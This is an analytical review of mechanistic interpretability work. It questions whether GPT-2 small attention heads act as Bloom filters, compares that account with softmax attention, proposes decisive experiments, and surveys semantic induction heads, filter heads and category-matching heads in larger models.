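A Bloom filter gives more false positives as it fills. If an attention head works the same way, it should flag more new tokens as repeats as the number of different tokens in the context grows. Balogh tested this in GPT-2 small and concluded that one head, L1H11, follows the Bloom filter formula almost exactly. Its false positive rate rises and levels off as the formula predicts, but ordinary softmax attention can produce the same curve.

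### The capacity experiment

In the first version of the experiment, sequences with more distinct tokens were also longer, so either change could have caused the errors. Balogh then fixed the length at 200 tokens. Each sequence has a prefix of n distinct tokens, five probe tokens that have not occurred before, and padding for the rest. A probe counts as a false positive if the head gives the prefix more than 0.1 of its attention in total. The table shows the false positive rate for prefixes of 5 to 180 distinct tokens.

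| Head | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 180 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| L0H1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| L1H11 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L3H0 and control heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The control heads are L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10. All the percentages are consistent with 150 probes at each prefix size (30 sequences of five probes each). If so, L0H5 made one error in the whole experiment, and L0H1 went from two errors to six.

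Balogh interprets these results as three kinds of behaviour. L1H11 is a classic Bloom filter with a very small capacity. Its error rate fits the formula p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k with m ≈ 5 bits and k = 0.86 hash functions, and R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is 1.0. The earlier experiment with varying lengths gave a similar fit (6.4 bits and 0.91 hash functions), which suggests that the number of different tokens matters and the length does not. L0H1 and L0H5 are high-capacity filters that work by an unknown mechanism, and L3H0 is not a membership tester.

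On this reading, two heads detect repeats precisely and a third gives a graded signal of how full the context is. Training on next-token prediction alone would have produced something close to a Bloom filter. Balogh relies mainly on the shape of the results, a steady rise to saturation in one head and no saturation in two others, because he accepts that five points are too few for a strong statistical comparison. He also argues that the surviving heads are more credible because the same control eliminated L3H0, previously his best candidate.

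### What the fit can show

The R² of 1.0 is weak evidence because the formula has two adjustable numbers and only two of the five measurements are below 100%. Many curves that level off at 100% can pass through those two points, and the other three then fit automatically.

The fitted number of hash functions is also a problem. A Bloom filter can have one hash function or several, but not 0.86 of one. Setting k to 1 simplifies the formula to

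p ≈ 1 − e^(−n/m)

With m = 5.07, this gives error rates of 62.7% for five tokens and 98.1% for 20. The second rate amounts to 147 errors in 150 probes, and the experiment found 146. A filter with one hash function therefore fits about as well as one with 0.86 hash functions, with R² still above 0.999.

This makes the Bloom filter reading viable again, but the fit doesn't establish it, because the simplified formula describes any process in which each prefix token independently has about an 18% chance of causing a false positive. A five-bit array is only one such process.

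Balogh compared the Bloom filter formula with four alternatives, including a softmax model. The Bloom filter scored clearly best on AIC, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. But the comparison used L3H0's data from the first experiment, which he later rejected. He considers the result still valid for L1H11, but notes that the five data points give the comparison limited power.

### The same curve from softmax

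Softmax attention can produce a rising error rate without any bit array. Suppose a new token can attend to itself and to n prefix tokens that do not match it. Let Δ be the amount by which its score with itself exceeds its score with a mismatch. The prefix then receives this share of the attention:

n / (n + e^Δ)

Each additional prefix token takes a little more attention, so the share rises with n and approaches 100%. It passes the threshold of 0.1 when n is greater than e^Δ / 9, or equivalently when

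Δ < ln(9n)

The cut-off is 3.8 for five tokens, 5.2 for 20 and 7.4 for 180. At each load, the false positive rate is the share of probe tokens whose Δ is below the cut-off.

If Δ in L1H11 follows a bell curve across tokens, with a mean of 3.53 and a standard deviation of 0.86, the predicted false positive rates are 62.6% for five tokens, 97.3% for 20, and at least 99.9% for 50 or more. This model also has two adjustable numbers and fits all five measurements, so the experiment cannot distinguish it from a Bloom filter.

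A larger Δ would explain the heads that do not fill up. In the earlier worked example, a match scored 8 points more than a mismatch. With that advantage, 180 mismatches receive only 5.7% of the attention, which is below the threshold. L0H5 may therefore need only a stronger preference for identical tokens, not a special high-capacity mechanism. If its advantage is about 8, false positives should become common after about 330 different tokens. GPT-2 can handle 1,024 tokens, so an experiment could check this.

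The experiment's error measure makes saturation more likely because it adds up attention over the whole prefix. Five tokens must receive an average of 2% each to cause a false positive, but 180 tokens need an average of only 0.06%. A head could therefore give each mismatch very little attention and still reach 100% on this measure.

#### L1H11 can still tell repeats apart

A full Bloom filter returns yes for every item, even those never added. L1H11 does not seem to reach that state. On Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens, it still gave the first occurrence of a repeated token 22.6 times as much attention as in the comparison without repeats. Many of those passages must contain far more than 20 different tokens, the number at which the supposed five-bit filter is nearly full.

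The softmax account predicts this. Suppose a repeated token has one earlier copy among 180 prefix tokens, and Δ is 3.53. The copy receives about 14% of the attention, while each mismatch receives 0.4%. The copy still stands out clearly, although the mismatches together receive much more attention.

#### Problems for the softmax account

The formula leaves out the padding. If L1H11 scored padding like any other mismatch, a prefix of five tokens could receive at most about 3% of the attention, and the false positive rate would be zero instead of 62.7%. The softmax account therefore works only if padding attracts much less attention than the prefix tokens, or if one of the prefix tokens attracts much more than the others. The earlier experiment, which varied the length, probably needed no padding, and it produced a similar curve for L1H11.

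The earlier sentence tests also predict too many errors for two of the heads. In those tests, an unrepeated token gave a random earlier position an average of 0.9% of its attention in L1H11, 0.6% in L0H5 and 0.3% in L0H1. If mismatches always received this much, total stray attention would pass 0.1 at roughly 11, 18 and 36 tokens. The estimate is about right for L1H11, but L0H5 and L0H1 rarely pass the threshold even at 180 tokens.

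A few unusual pairs of tokens may have inflated the averages. For example, L0H5 treats some very common tokens as copies of one another, and random probes would seldom include them. L0H1's attention also fades with distance, which would reduce its stray attention to a long prefix. Measuring Δ separately for each token would show whether these explanations are enough.

The assumption that a new token attends mainly to itself has some independent support. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists both L0H1 and L1H11 among its ten "identity heads", the heads in GPT-2 small whose attention stays closest to the current position.

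### Why 64 dimensions are not 64 bits

Balogh's 64-bit filter is a poor comparison for L0H1 and L0H5 because a head stores 64 numbers for every token, not 64 bits in total.

The number of dimensions limits how well a head can tell tokens apart, not how many tokens it can store. Even if only the sign of each number in a key mattered, 64 dimensions would allow about 18 billion billion different keys, while GPT-2's vocabulary has only 50,257 tokens.

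Adding an item to a Bloom filter can change its answer for unrelated items, but a new token leaves an attention head's earlier keys unchanged, so the head does not fill up. In the first layer, the score between two tokens at given positions is the same whether the context contains five other tokens or 180. Errors increase as the context grows only because small amounts of attention add up, or because a longer prefix is more likely to contain a token that resembles the probe.

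The fitted capacity of five bits does not measure L1H11's storage, because a single key in that head takes up 1,024 bits at 16 bits per number.

### What does L3H0 do?

In the first experiment, L3H0 looked like the best example of a Bloom filter. Its curve fitted the Bloom filter formula with an R² of 0.99, using a capacity of 59 bits and 2.16 hash functions. But with the sequence length fixed, its false positive rate was 100% at every load. Balogh concluded that L3H0 attends to all earlier text, whether or not the current token has occurred there, and that differences in sequence length had produced the original curve.

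#### Evidence that L3H0 detects repeats

Most other studies support the older view that L3H0 is a duplicate-token head. Its high duplicate score in the name-task study and its autoencoder features both suggest this role. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* recomputed the scores and still classed L0H1 and L3H0 as duplicate-token heads. Its only change was to replace L0H10 with L0H5.

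L3H0 also contributes to the name task, though less than the other duplicate-token heads. When Wang and colleagues removed L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 from their circuit, the logit difference was 0.60. Restoring L3H0 alone raised it to 1.05, compared with 1.66 for L0H10 and 1.90 for L0H1. *Weights Read and Write Features* found from the weights that the component of L3H0 that writes the "duplicate name" signal is among the strongest inputs to two components of L8H6, an S-inhibition head. Both of those components respond more strongly when a name is repeated.

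Balogh's sentence tests are hard to reconcile with his conclusion. L3H0 gave 0.277 of its attention to the first occurrence of a repeated word, but only 0.005 to a random earlier position when there was no repeat. He explains the 0.277 by saying that a head that attends to all earlier text will also attend to repeats. But attending to all earlier text would raise both figures, and L3H0's baseline of 0.005 is slightly lower than L0H5's.

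#### Could the first position explain the 100% rates?

First-position attention could reconcile these results if L3H0 attends to an earlier copy of a token when there is one and to the first token otherwise. Most of the attention from every new probe would then go to the first token. If the experiment counts that token as part of the prefix, every new probe would be a false positive, regardless of the prefix's length.

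The control heads fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that L5H5 and L6H9 have two of the five highest induction scores in GPT-2 small, so these heads attend selectively rather than to all earlier text. A new probe has no earlier match, yet both heads also have false positive rates of 100%. A rate of 100% therefore cannot show that L3H0 attends to everything.

The heads' layers are also consistent with this. L3H0 and the controls are in layers 3 to 7, within the range where Ran-Milo and colleagues found that more than half of attention goes to the first position on average. L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 are in layers 0 and 1, where the effect is weaker.

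General attention to earlier text is also unlikely to explain the result for the shortest prefix. A head that spread its attention evenly over a sequence of 200 tokens would give a five-token prefix about 2.5% of it, well below the threshold. A rate of 100% requires attention to concentrate on those five tokens, unless the prefix total also includes the padding.

The explanation works only if the capacity experiment counted attention to the first position and the sentence tests left it out of the baseline, which could hardly be as low as 0.005 otherwise. This could have happened by accident, because TransformerLens, the software Balogh used, normally adds a start marker to text but not to a ready-made list of token numbers. The default attention would then have gone to the marker in the sentence tests and to a prefix token in the capacity experiment. This is a conjecture, but checking how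 the code in the paper's public repository builds the sequences and adds up the attention would confirm or refute it.

#### The length explanation

A second control makes it less likely that length alone produced L3H0's original curve. Balogh kept the number of different tokens at 50 and varied the sequence length from 55 to 200, and L3H0's false positive rate was 100% throughout. A 55-token sequence has room only for the 50 tokens and the five probes, so it should closely resemble the original experiment with 50 different tokens. But the curve fitted to the original data gives a false positive rate of only 69% at 50 tokens.

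The two experiments must therefore have differed in something besides length. Perhaps only one of them used a start marker, which would also fit the first-position explanation.

Nainani and colleagues studied prompts in which both names repeat and found that L0H1 and L0H10 behaved almost the same in the full model and in the isolated name circuit. L3H0 responded about equally to both repeated names in the full model, but favoured the repeated subject much more strongly in the circuit. L3H0 therefore depends on signals from earlier components, which can make its behaviour sensitive to how a test is designed.

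Wang and colleagues rank L3H0's duplicate score in the top three, while Balogh ranks it 50th. The disagreement remains unexplained, because all three studies that measured the score report using the same kind of repeated random sequence. Overall, the evidence still favours calling L3H0 a duplicate-token head, and none of it suggests that the head is a Bloom filter.

### Do the heads act as separate hash functions?

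A Bloom filter returns yes only when an item passes the check for every hash function, so three independent checks that each let through 10% of new items together let through only 0.1%. Balogh asked whether the heads could work together this way, each acting as one hash function.

He tested 600 new tokens and recorded which of the four original candidate heads produced a false positive on each. For each pair of heads, he calculated the phi coefficient, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average was 0.13, and pairs ranged from 0.08 (L0H1 and L0H5) to 0.18 (L0H5 and L3H0). Only one of the 600 tokens produced a false positive in all four heads, and requiring all four to agree still detected every true repeat.

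A low phi coefficient is weak evidence of independence when the two heads have very different error rates. Suppose one head makes errors on 1% of new tokens and another on 80%. Even if the second head makes every error the first one does, phi is only 0.05. Any pair of L1H11 and one of the precise heads is likely to have a low phi for this reason.

When both heads rarely make errors, phi depends on very few cases. Suppose L0H5 made 6 errors in 600 and L0H1 made 18. A single shared error would then give a phi of 0.08.

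The low combined error rate also doesn't depend on the heads working together. In the capacity experiment, L0H5 made no errors with up to 100 different tokens, so requiring a second head to respond as well could not have lowered its error rate. L0H5 made one error at 180 tokens, but L1H11 responded to every probe at that size, so it would not have prevented the error. Balogh acknowledges that the low combined rate comes mainly from L0H1 and L0H5.

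The 600 probes also seem to come from different conditions than the table. About 20% of them triggered none of the four heads, which would be impossible if L3H0 responded to every new token. Its phi coefficients would also be undefined in that case, because a constant output has no variation to correlate. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the heads behave under the fixed-length conditions. No experiment has shown that any later component combines the heads' outputs by requiring them to agree.

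### A network that does learn binary hashes

A toy network from 2026 shows what stronger evidence of a Bloom filter could look like. It received a small set of tokens, mixed into one vector, and had to give each of them the same probability and the rest of the vocabulary almost none. The vocabulary had many more tokens than the vector had dimensions, so the network could not give each token its own dimension. It had a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

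After training, the network's input weights fell into two clearly separated groups. Treating one group as 0 and the other as 1 gives each token a sparse binary code, like the set of bits that a Bloom filter assigns to an item. The output weights had the same pattern.

The codes suggest how the network works:

1. The input vector adds together the codes of all the tokens in the set. Where codes overlap, the values are larger.
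2. The hidden layer reduces these differences, so that the result mainly shows which bits at least one token has set.
3. The output layer compares this result with the code of every token in the vocabulary. A token gets the highest score if the set covers its whole code.

The errors follow the same pattern. Most inputs produce almost no error. Occasionally, however, the tokens in the set together cover every bit of the code of a token outside it, and the network gives this false positive about as much probability as the real members. Tokens with one bit missing get much less.

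This is much closer to a Bloom filter than anything known about L1H11, because the stored items share one vector and the codes are visible in the weights. But the author considers the explanation of the network's weights incomplete and says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. The network's task also suits this solution unusually well, and the network contains no attention.

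The example suggests that a better place to look in a language model is a head that spreads its attention evenly over the context, such as L0H11. Such a head adds the values of many tokens into one vector, which an MLP could compare with the current token. The tokens would share a fixed amount of storage, as in a Bloom filter, whereas L1H11 compares the current token with each stored key separately.

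### Tests that would decide the matter

Repeating the prefix tokens would distinguish a Bloom filter from softmax attention without any analysis of the weights. The prefix could contain five different tokens, each appearing 36 times, for a total of 180. Inserting an item again does not change a Bloom filter, so L1H11's false positive rate should stay near 63%. On the softmax account, all 180 positions take attention from the probe, so the rate should be close to 100%. The experiment should leave the first position out of the total and include probes that are repeats. Comparing the attention on an earlier copy with the attention on the strongest mismatch would then show whether the head loses the ability to detect repeats or only exceeds the threshold.

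#### Reading the scores from the weights

The query and key weights could provide a stricter test. McDougall and colleagues made a comparison across the whole vocabulary for L10H7, and repeating it for L0H1 and L0H5 would show whether these heads match identical tokens in general. For L1H11, researchers would first have to pass each token through the preceding layer.

The calculation would also give Δ for each token, so researchers could test the softmax account without fitting any parameters. A probe should become a false positive once the prefix has more than e^Δ / 9 tokens. If the account is right, Δ should average about 3.5 in L1H11 and exceed 7.4 for nearly all tokens in L0H5. If the weights give very different values, the account is wrong or incomplete. McDougall and colleagues warn that such an idealised calculation does not fully represent how a head behaves, so researchers should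 also compare the results with scores on real text.

Looking for binary codes in the keys would be less conclusive. Rotating a head's keys and queries together leaves its scores unchanged, so a code could be present even if no single coordinate of the keys takes only two values. The toy network doesn't have this problem because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron's value has a fixed meaning.

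#### Changing the weights

Editing the weights would show whether the model uses the match. *Weights Read and Write Features* removed one query component and one key component from L8H6, and the head's attention to the repeated name fell sharply. Researchers could similarly remove the part of L0H5's weights that matches a token with itself. If L0H5's purpose is to test membership, its attention to earlier copies should disappear, and predictions should get worse mainly after repeats.

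Such an edit may have to cover several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that one head in a small language model, L1H1, showed previous-token attention most clearly, but that the query and key components behind this behaviour also extended into other heads in the same layer. If repeat detection is similarly spread out, removing it from L0H5 alone could leave much of it intact and make it look as if the model doesn't need repeat detection.

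A different intervention could test whether later layers use L1H11 to estimate how many different tokens the context contains. Researchers could run GPT-2 on a long text and replace L1H11's output at a new token with its output for the same token, at the same position, after a prefix with only five different tokens. If later layers do use the head this way, the replacement should make the model behave as though fewer different tokens had occurred, and the effect should be similar for many unrelated tokens. Replacing the outputs of other heads in layer 1 should not have this effect.

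## Do the heads also respond to similar words and to categories?

Heads that detect repeated tokens in GPT-2 small also respond, more weakly, to tokens with similar embeddings. Most synonyms are too far apart in the embedding space to cause this response, so it is not quite a response to meaning. Larger models have other heads that match by meaning. Some pick the fruit out of a list, and one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends to the city that is in the wrong country.

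### Near matches in GPT-2

Balogh measured how similar a new token must be to an earlier one before a head treats it as a repeat. He put 100 target words into sentences such as "The chapter was noted and the chapter was confirmed", then replaced the second occurrence with words at ten levels of cosine similarity, from 0.9 (nearly the same direction) down to 0 (at right angles). For "chapter", the replacements included "sections" at 0.9, "trilogy" at 0.5 and "sulfur" at 0.1. With the exact repeats, 84 synonyms and 100 unrelated control words, this made 1,284 sentences.

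A replacement counted as a false positive if it gave the target word more than 0.1 of its attention.

| Head | Attention at similarity 0.9, as a share of attention to an exact repeat | False positives at 0.9 | False positives at lower similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H5 | 17% | 37% | 0% by 0.5 |
| L0H1 | 44% | 58% | 0% by 0.4 |
| L1H11 | 50% | 85% | 17% at 0.5, 1% at 0.4 |
| L3H0 | 53% | 59% | 0% by 0.4 |

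Synonyms rarely caused false positives because their average similarity in GPT-2's embeddings is only about 0.4 to 0.5. The false positive rate was 15% in L1H11 and zero in L0H5. In the earlier doctor and physician sentences, L1H11 seemed to respond more strongly, giving synonyms 29% as much attention as exact repeats. This is an average of about 0.14, which is above the threshold. The two results are compatible only if a few synonyms received far more attention than the rest, or if the two sets of words differed.

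The sweep also casts doubt on Balogh's conclusion that L3H0 attends to all earlier text. A head that spread its attention evenly over the seven words up to "sulfur" would give "chapter" 0.14, which would count as a false positive, but L3H0 produced no false positives for unrelated words. Default attention to the first position would explain this better, since "chapter" is the second word.

### A filter or a dot product?

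Balogh concludes that the heads work like distance-sensitive Bloom filters, which return yes for items close to a stored one. His main evidence is the smooth decline in false positives as similarity falls. Ordinary softmax attention predicts the same decline. Suppose that an exact copy splits the attention evenly with the current position, and that a near match scores δ points lower than a copy. If the other words receive almost nothing, the near match gets this share:

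1 / (1 + e^δ)

The share starts at one half and falls smoothly as δ grows. The averages in the table would require a word at similarity 0.9 to score about 2.4 points below an exact copy in L0H5, but only 1.1 points below in L1H11. Precise and broad heads could therefore differ only in how steeply their scores fall as similarity decreases.

The sizes of the responses are evidence against hashing. A filter cannot distinguish items with the same hash values, so it responds to a false positive exactly as it does to a real member. In L0H5, 37% of the words at similarity 0.9 passed the threshold, but the average attention was only 17% of the exact-repeat level. The false positives must therefore have received, on average, less than half the attention of a real repeat (17 divided by 37 is 46%), so a later component could in principle tell the two apart.

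The experiment also does not test membership in a set, because it measures attention to only one target word per sentence. Adding unrelated words should make false positives more likely in a distance-sensitive Bloom filter, whereas in softmax attention extra words take a little attention away from each near match. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by keeping one word at similarity 0.9 while lengthening the rest of the sentence.

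Balogh suggests that a precise head and a broad one together give the model membership signals at several levels of detail. The curves show that these signals are available, but he did not test whether any later layer compares them.

### False positives as a hallucination alarm

Balogh proposes using the heads' false positives to warn of hallucination, in which a language model produces statements that are false or unsupported by its source text. He argues that if a head attends strongly to a position that doesn't contain the current token, the model has registered a memory of something that isn't there. Monitoring would take little extra computation because the model already computes the attention. The paper does not test this proposal, and none of its experiments measures factual errors.

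A false positive about a token is very different from a false statement. If a source says that the doctor examined the patient, a summary saying that the patient examined the doctor is wrong, even though every word in it appears in the source. A summary that says "physician" instead of "doctor" is correct but could set off the alarm. L0H1 also produced a few false positives in the capacity experiment, where the sequences made no claims. The alarm would also come late, because a head can compare a token with earlier ones only after the model has produced it.

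To support the proposal, a study would have to use answers with known errors and show that false positives are more common at those errors than elsewhere. The signal should also improve on predictions made from simpler measures, such as the length of an answer or the model's own confidence, and work on texts that the researchers did not use to choose the threshold. Because most tokens are not errors, most alarms could be false even if the signal is fairly accurate. In a hypothetical case where 1% of tokens are errors, and the signal raises an alarm at 80% of them and at 5% of the other tokens, only 14% of the alarms would mark an error.

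Other research gives little reason to expect a reliable signal from a few early heads. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) compared attention in correct and incorrect answers and found that the differences were largest in the middle layers, with most of the signal coming from many scattered heads. In models that process both images and text, *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) found that no single attention measure was linked to hallucination in the same direction across heads, models and tasks. For example, more attention to the image was associated with more hallucination on one test set and less on another. A fixed threshold on L0H5 or L1H11 would be unreliable if the direction changed in this way.

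### Induction by meaning

Induction heads can also match tokens that are not identical. In a replication included in the 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research examined induction heads in two-layer models. Replacing a head's attention with a simple rule based mostly on exact matches preserved about 65% of its benefit to prediction. The OV circuit copied tokens somewhat loosely, so it could also promote words similar in meaning to the copied token.

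Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match words across languages, pairs of antonyms, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Others match the first item of one list with the first item of another. In the head that matches "gleam" with "dream", only the QK circuit matches loosely. Once the head attends to the line break after "dream", its OV circuit promotes a line break, as a literal induction head's would.

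Literal copying and copying by meaning can depend on different heads. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. If a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", a head that copies the whole word should make "ax" more likely even before the model has produced "w". The researchers ranked heads by this effect and by how much they helped copy single random tokens. Few heads ranked near the top on both measures.

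Ablation supported the distinction. Mean-ablating the whole-word heads made Llama-2-7B worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Mean-ablating the token-copying heads had nearly the opposite effect. The model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still copy English words. With 32 of these heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "in many cases" to "many times". The results for Pythia were less clear.

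### Filter heads

Filter heads attend to the items in a list that meet a criterion. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) named them after the filter function in programming, which returns the items that pass a test. Their paper, *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, and most of its experiments use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

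A typical prompt contains a list (a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen) and then a question about which item is a fruit. At the end of the prompt, filter heads such as L35H19 attend to the peach. The researchers propose that the query encodes the criterion "is a fruit" while each key encodes what the item is. To test this, they copied the heads' queries from one such prompt into another with a different list and question, such as which item is a vehicle. If the queries carry the criterion, the model should choose the fruit in the second list.

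The model did so in 86.3% of cases. The intervention changed 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. Changing the same number of random heads or token-copying induction heads never worked, and changing whole-word induction heads worked in 8% of cases.

The table shows how often variations of this test produced the predicted answer. The researchers selected the heads using categories of objects, so testing them on professions, nationalities, landmarks and rhymes shows whether they generalise.

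| Variation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The original list contains no item that meets the criterion | 80% |
| The researchers add the queries for two criteria, such as "fruit" and "vehicle", to find an item that meets either | 65% |
| The researchers also swap the keys of the matching item and another item, so the model should choose the other one | 78% |
| The criterion is a person's profession | 84% |
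| The criterion is a person's nationality | 50% |
| The criterion is the country of a landmark | 58% |
| The criterion is a rhyme | 4% |

The query must carry the criterion itself, because it still worked when the original list contained no fruit. This rules out the simpler explanation that the query encoded the answer, "peach", and then matched another fruit because the two are similar.

Asking the model to recall the relevant facts before it read the list raised success to 63% for nationalities and 67% for landmarks. The keys evidently work better when earlier layers have already retrieved the property. In Gemma-27B, the criterion also transferred between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, with success rates from 76% to 85%. It transferred about as well between a single-line list and a bulleted one.

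#### Finding an item and answering yes or no

Sen Sharma and colleagues also prevented the filter heads from reading the list by letting them attend only to the start marker. The model's accuracy at selecting an item fell to 22.5% on questions it had always answered correctly, compared with 99.6% when the researchers restricted random heads in the same way.

When the model instead had to say whether the list contained, for instance, any kitchen appliance, blocking the filter heads found for that task still left accuracy at 98.6%. The model must therefore have another way to answer this question, which is closer to a membership test because it requires only a yes or no. Filter heads mainly locate items, as duplicate-token heads do in the name task.

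#### A direction for each category

The criterion takes up very little of a head's capacity. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied filter heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. For each category, they multiplied queries and keys together and compared items that matched with items that did not:

ΔC = average of qᵀk over matching items − average of qᵀk over other items

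In this matrix, anything that affects both groups equally cancels out, which leaves the part of the score that comes from the match. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each needed only one direction. The researchers then swapped the keys of two items along these five directions. This moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, for example from a fruit to an animal, so the heads must use other information too.

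Matching individual objects took more directions. In heads that find which box contains a given object, such as jam, the part that identifies the object had 9 or 10 directions. A head that distinguishes every token in GPT-2's vocabulary probably needs many more.

### Marking items in advance

Filter heads matter much less when the question comes before the list. The model then already has the criterion when it processes each item, and it seems to mark the items that match. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced each item's internal representation with one for the same word from a neutral text, which keeps the word but removes any mark. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but only to 96% when it came last.

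The researchers also moved the mark to another prompt. They took an item's representation from a prompt in which it was the correct answer, inserted it into the other prompt, and made sure that no other item there carried a mark. When the question came first, the model favoured the marked item, even though it did not meet that prompt's criterion. The inserted mark had little effect when the question came last.

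Eager evaluation means computing a result in advance, and lazy evaluation means waiting until the result is needed. A model can use either method for a category, depending on where the question appears. It cannot mark the first "John" as a repeat in advance, because there is nothing to compare it with until the second "John" appears. After that, the result of the comparison works much like a mark, which the S-inhibition heads read later.

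### The city that does not belong

One head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 attends to items outside a set rather than to its members, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression. They generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in one country when only four are. From the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four in 98% of the sentences, compared with 20% expected by chance.

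The researchers traced this preference to the head's query and key weights. They calculated a query for each country and a key for each city from short, neutral sentences, then subtracted the averages. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. Before the head applied its weights, the similarity between countries and their own cities was 0.17, so the weights reverse its sign.

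The head gives low scores to the country's own cities, and the softmax shifts attention to the remaining tokens. The head therefore needs no separate signal that a city is foreign. The small counting model that Behrens and colleagues examined also used a reversed comparison.

Luger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything the head does. Some of the ordinary text that activates it has nothing to do with places. In other examples, it connects places in the same region when there is no odd one out. They think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

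A test on natural text gave mixed support. In the "Ivory Coast" example described earlier, which comes from a passage about Zambia, this head gave 0.87 of its attention to the word that carried information about that country. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced this to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But with the other 51 African countries, the median was only 0.27. These countries are as unrelated to the passage as Ivory Coast is, so something else must have contributed to the original 0.87.

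#### Attention to repeated and unusual symbols

Many heads in open models also favour the odd item in a sequence, but models do not necessarily depend on them. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol should be B. They distinguished novelty heads, which favour the symbol that occurs only once, from repetition heads, which favour repeated symbols. These labels are broad, as about 47% of all heads met their criterion for novelty heads and 18% met the one for repetition heads.

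In Llama-3.1-70B, zero-ablating the 800 heads most similar to the novelty pattern lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually brought it below 50%. Across the 17 models, removing repetition heads did more damage than removing random ones, by up to 11 percentage points on average. Pinier and colleagues stress that the names describe where the heads attend and do not establish what they compute. Luger and colleagues did not test what the model loses without the country head, so its function is not established either.

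### Seen before, or of the right kind?

Some heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 do produce something close to a yes or no about whether an object has a property. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they clash. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the queries of both groups, attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

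In effect, these heads test whether a colour belongs to a set of plausible colours that the model learned in training rather than from the context. They write different signals for a match and a clash, whereas L0H5 writes almost the same output for new and repeated tokens, apart from the positional part.

A simplified formula shows what matching by identity and by category have in common. Suppose that a token's vector has one part for its identity and another for its category. The score between tokens a and b is then roughly

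s(a, b) = α × same token + β × same category

where "same token" and "same category" are each 1 if true and 0 if false. A head that detects only exact repeats has a large α and a β of zero. A small positive β would add some attention to related words, as in L1H11. Filter heads rely mainly on β, with the category in the query coming from the question. Same-set suppression corresponds to a negative β. The method that Lee and colleagues used could estimate both numbers in GPT-2's heads, by comparing exact copies with synonyms and synonyms with unrelated words.

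Repeat tests and category tests check membership in different kinds of sets. In a repeat test, the set is the tokens seen so far, so whether "peach" belongs to it depends on the text and can change with every new word. In a category test, the text only provides the items to check, and a peach is a fruit regardless of the text. Categories also have less clear boundaries than exact repeats, since a tomato can reasonably count as a fruit or a vegetable.

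The two tests also require different amounts of earlier computation. L0H5 can compare tokens in the first layer because their embeddings already identify them. A filter head uses information about what each item is and what kind of item is requested, which earlier layers have to compute first. This fits the concentration of filter heads in the middle of the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.
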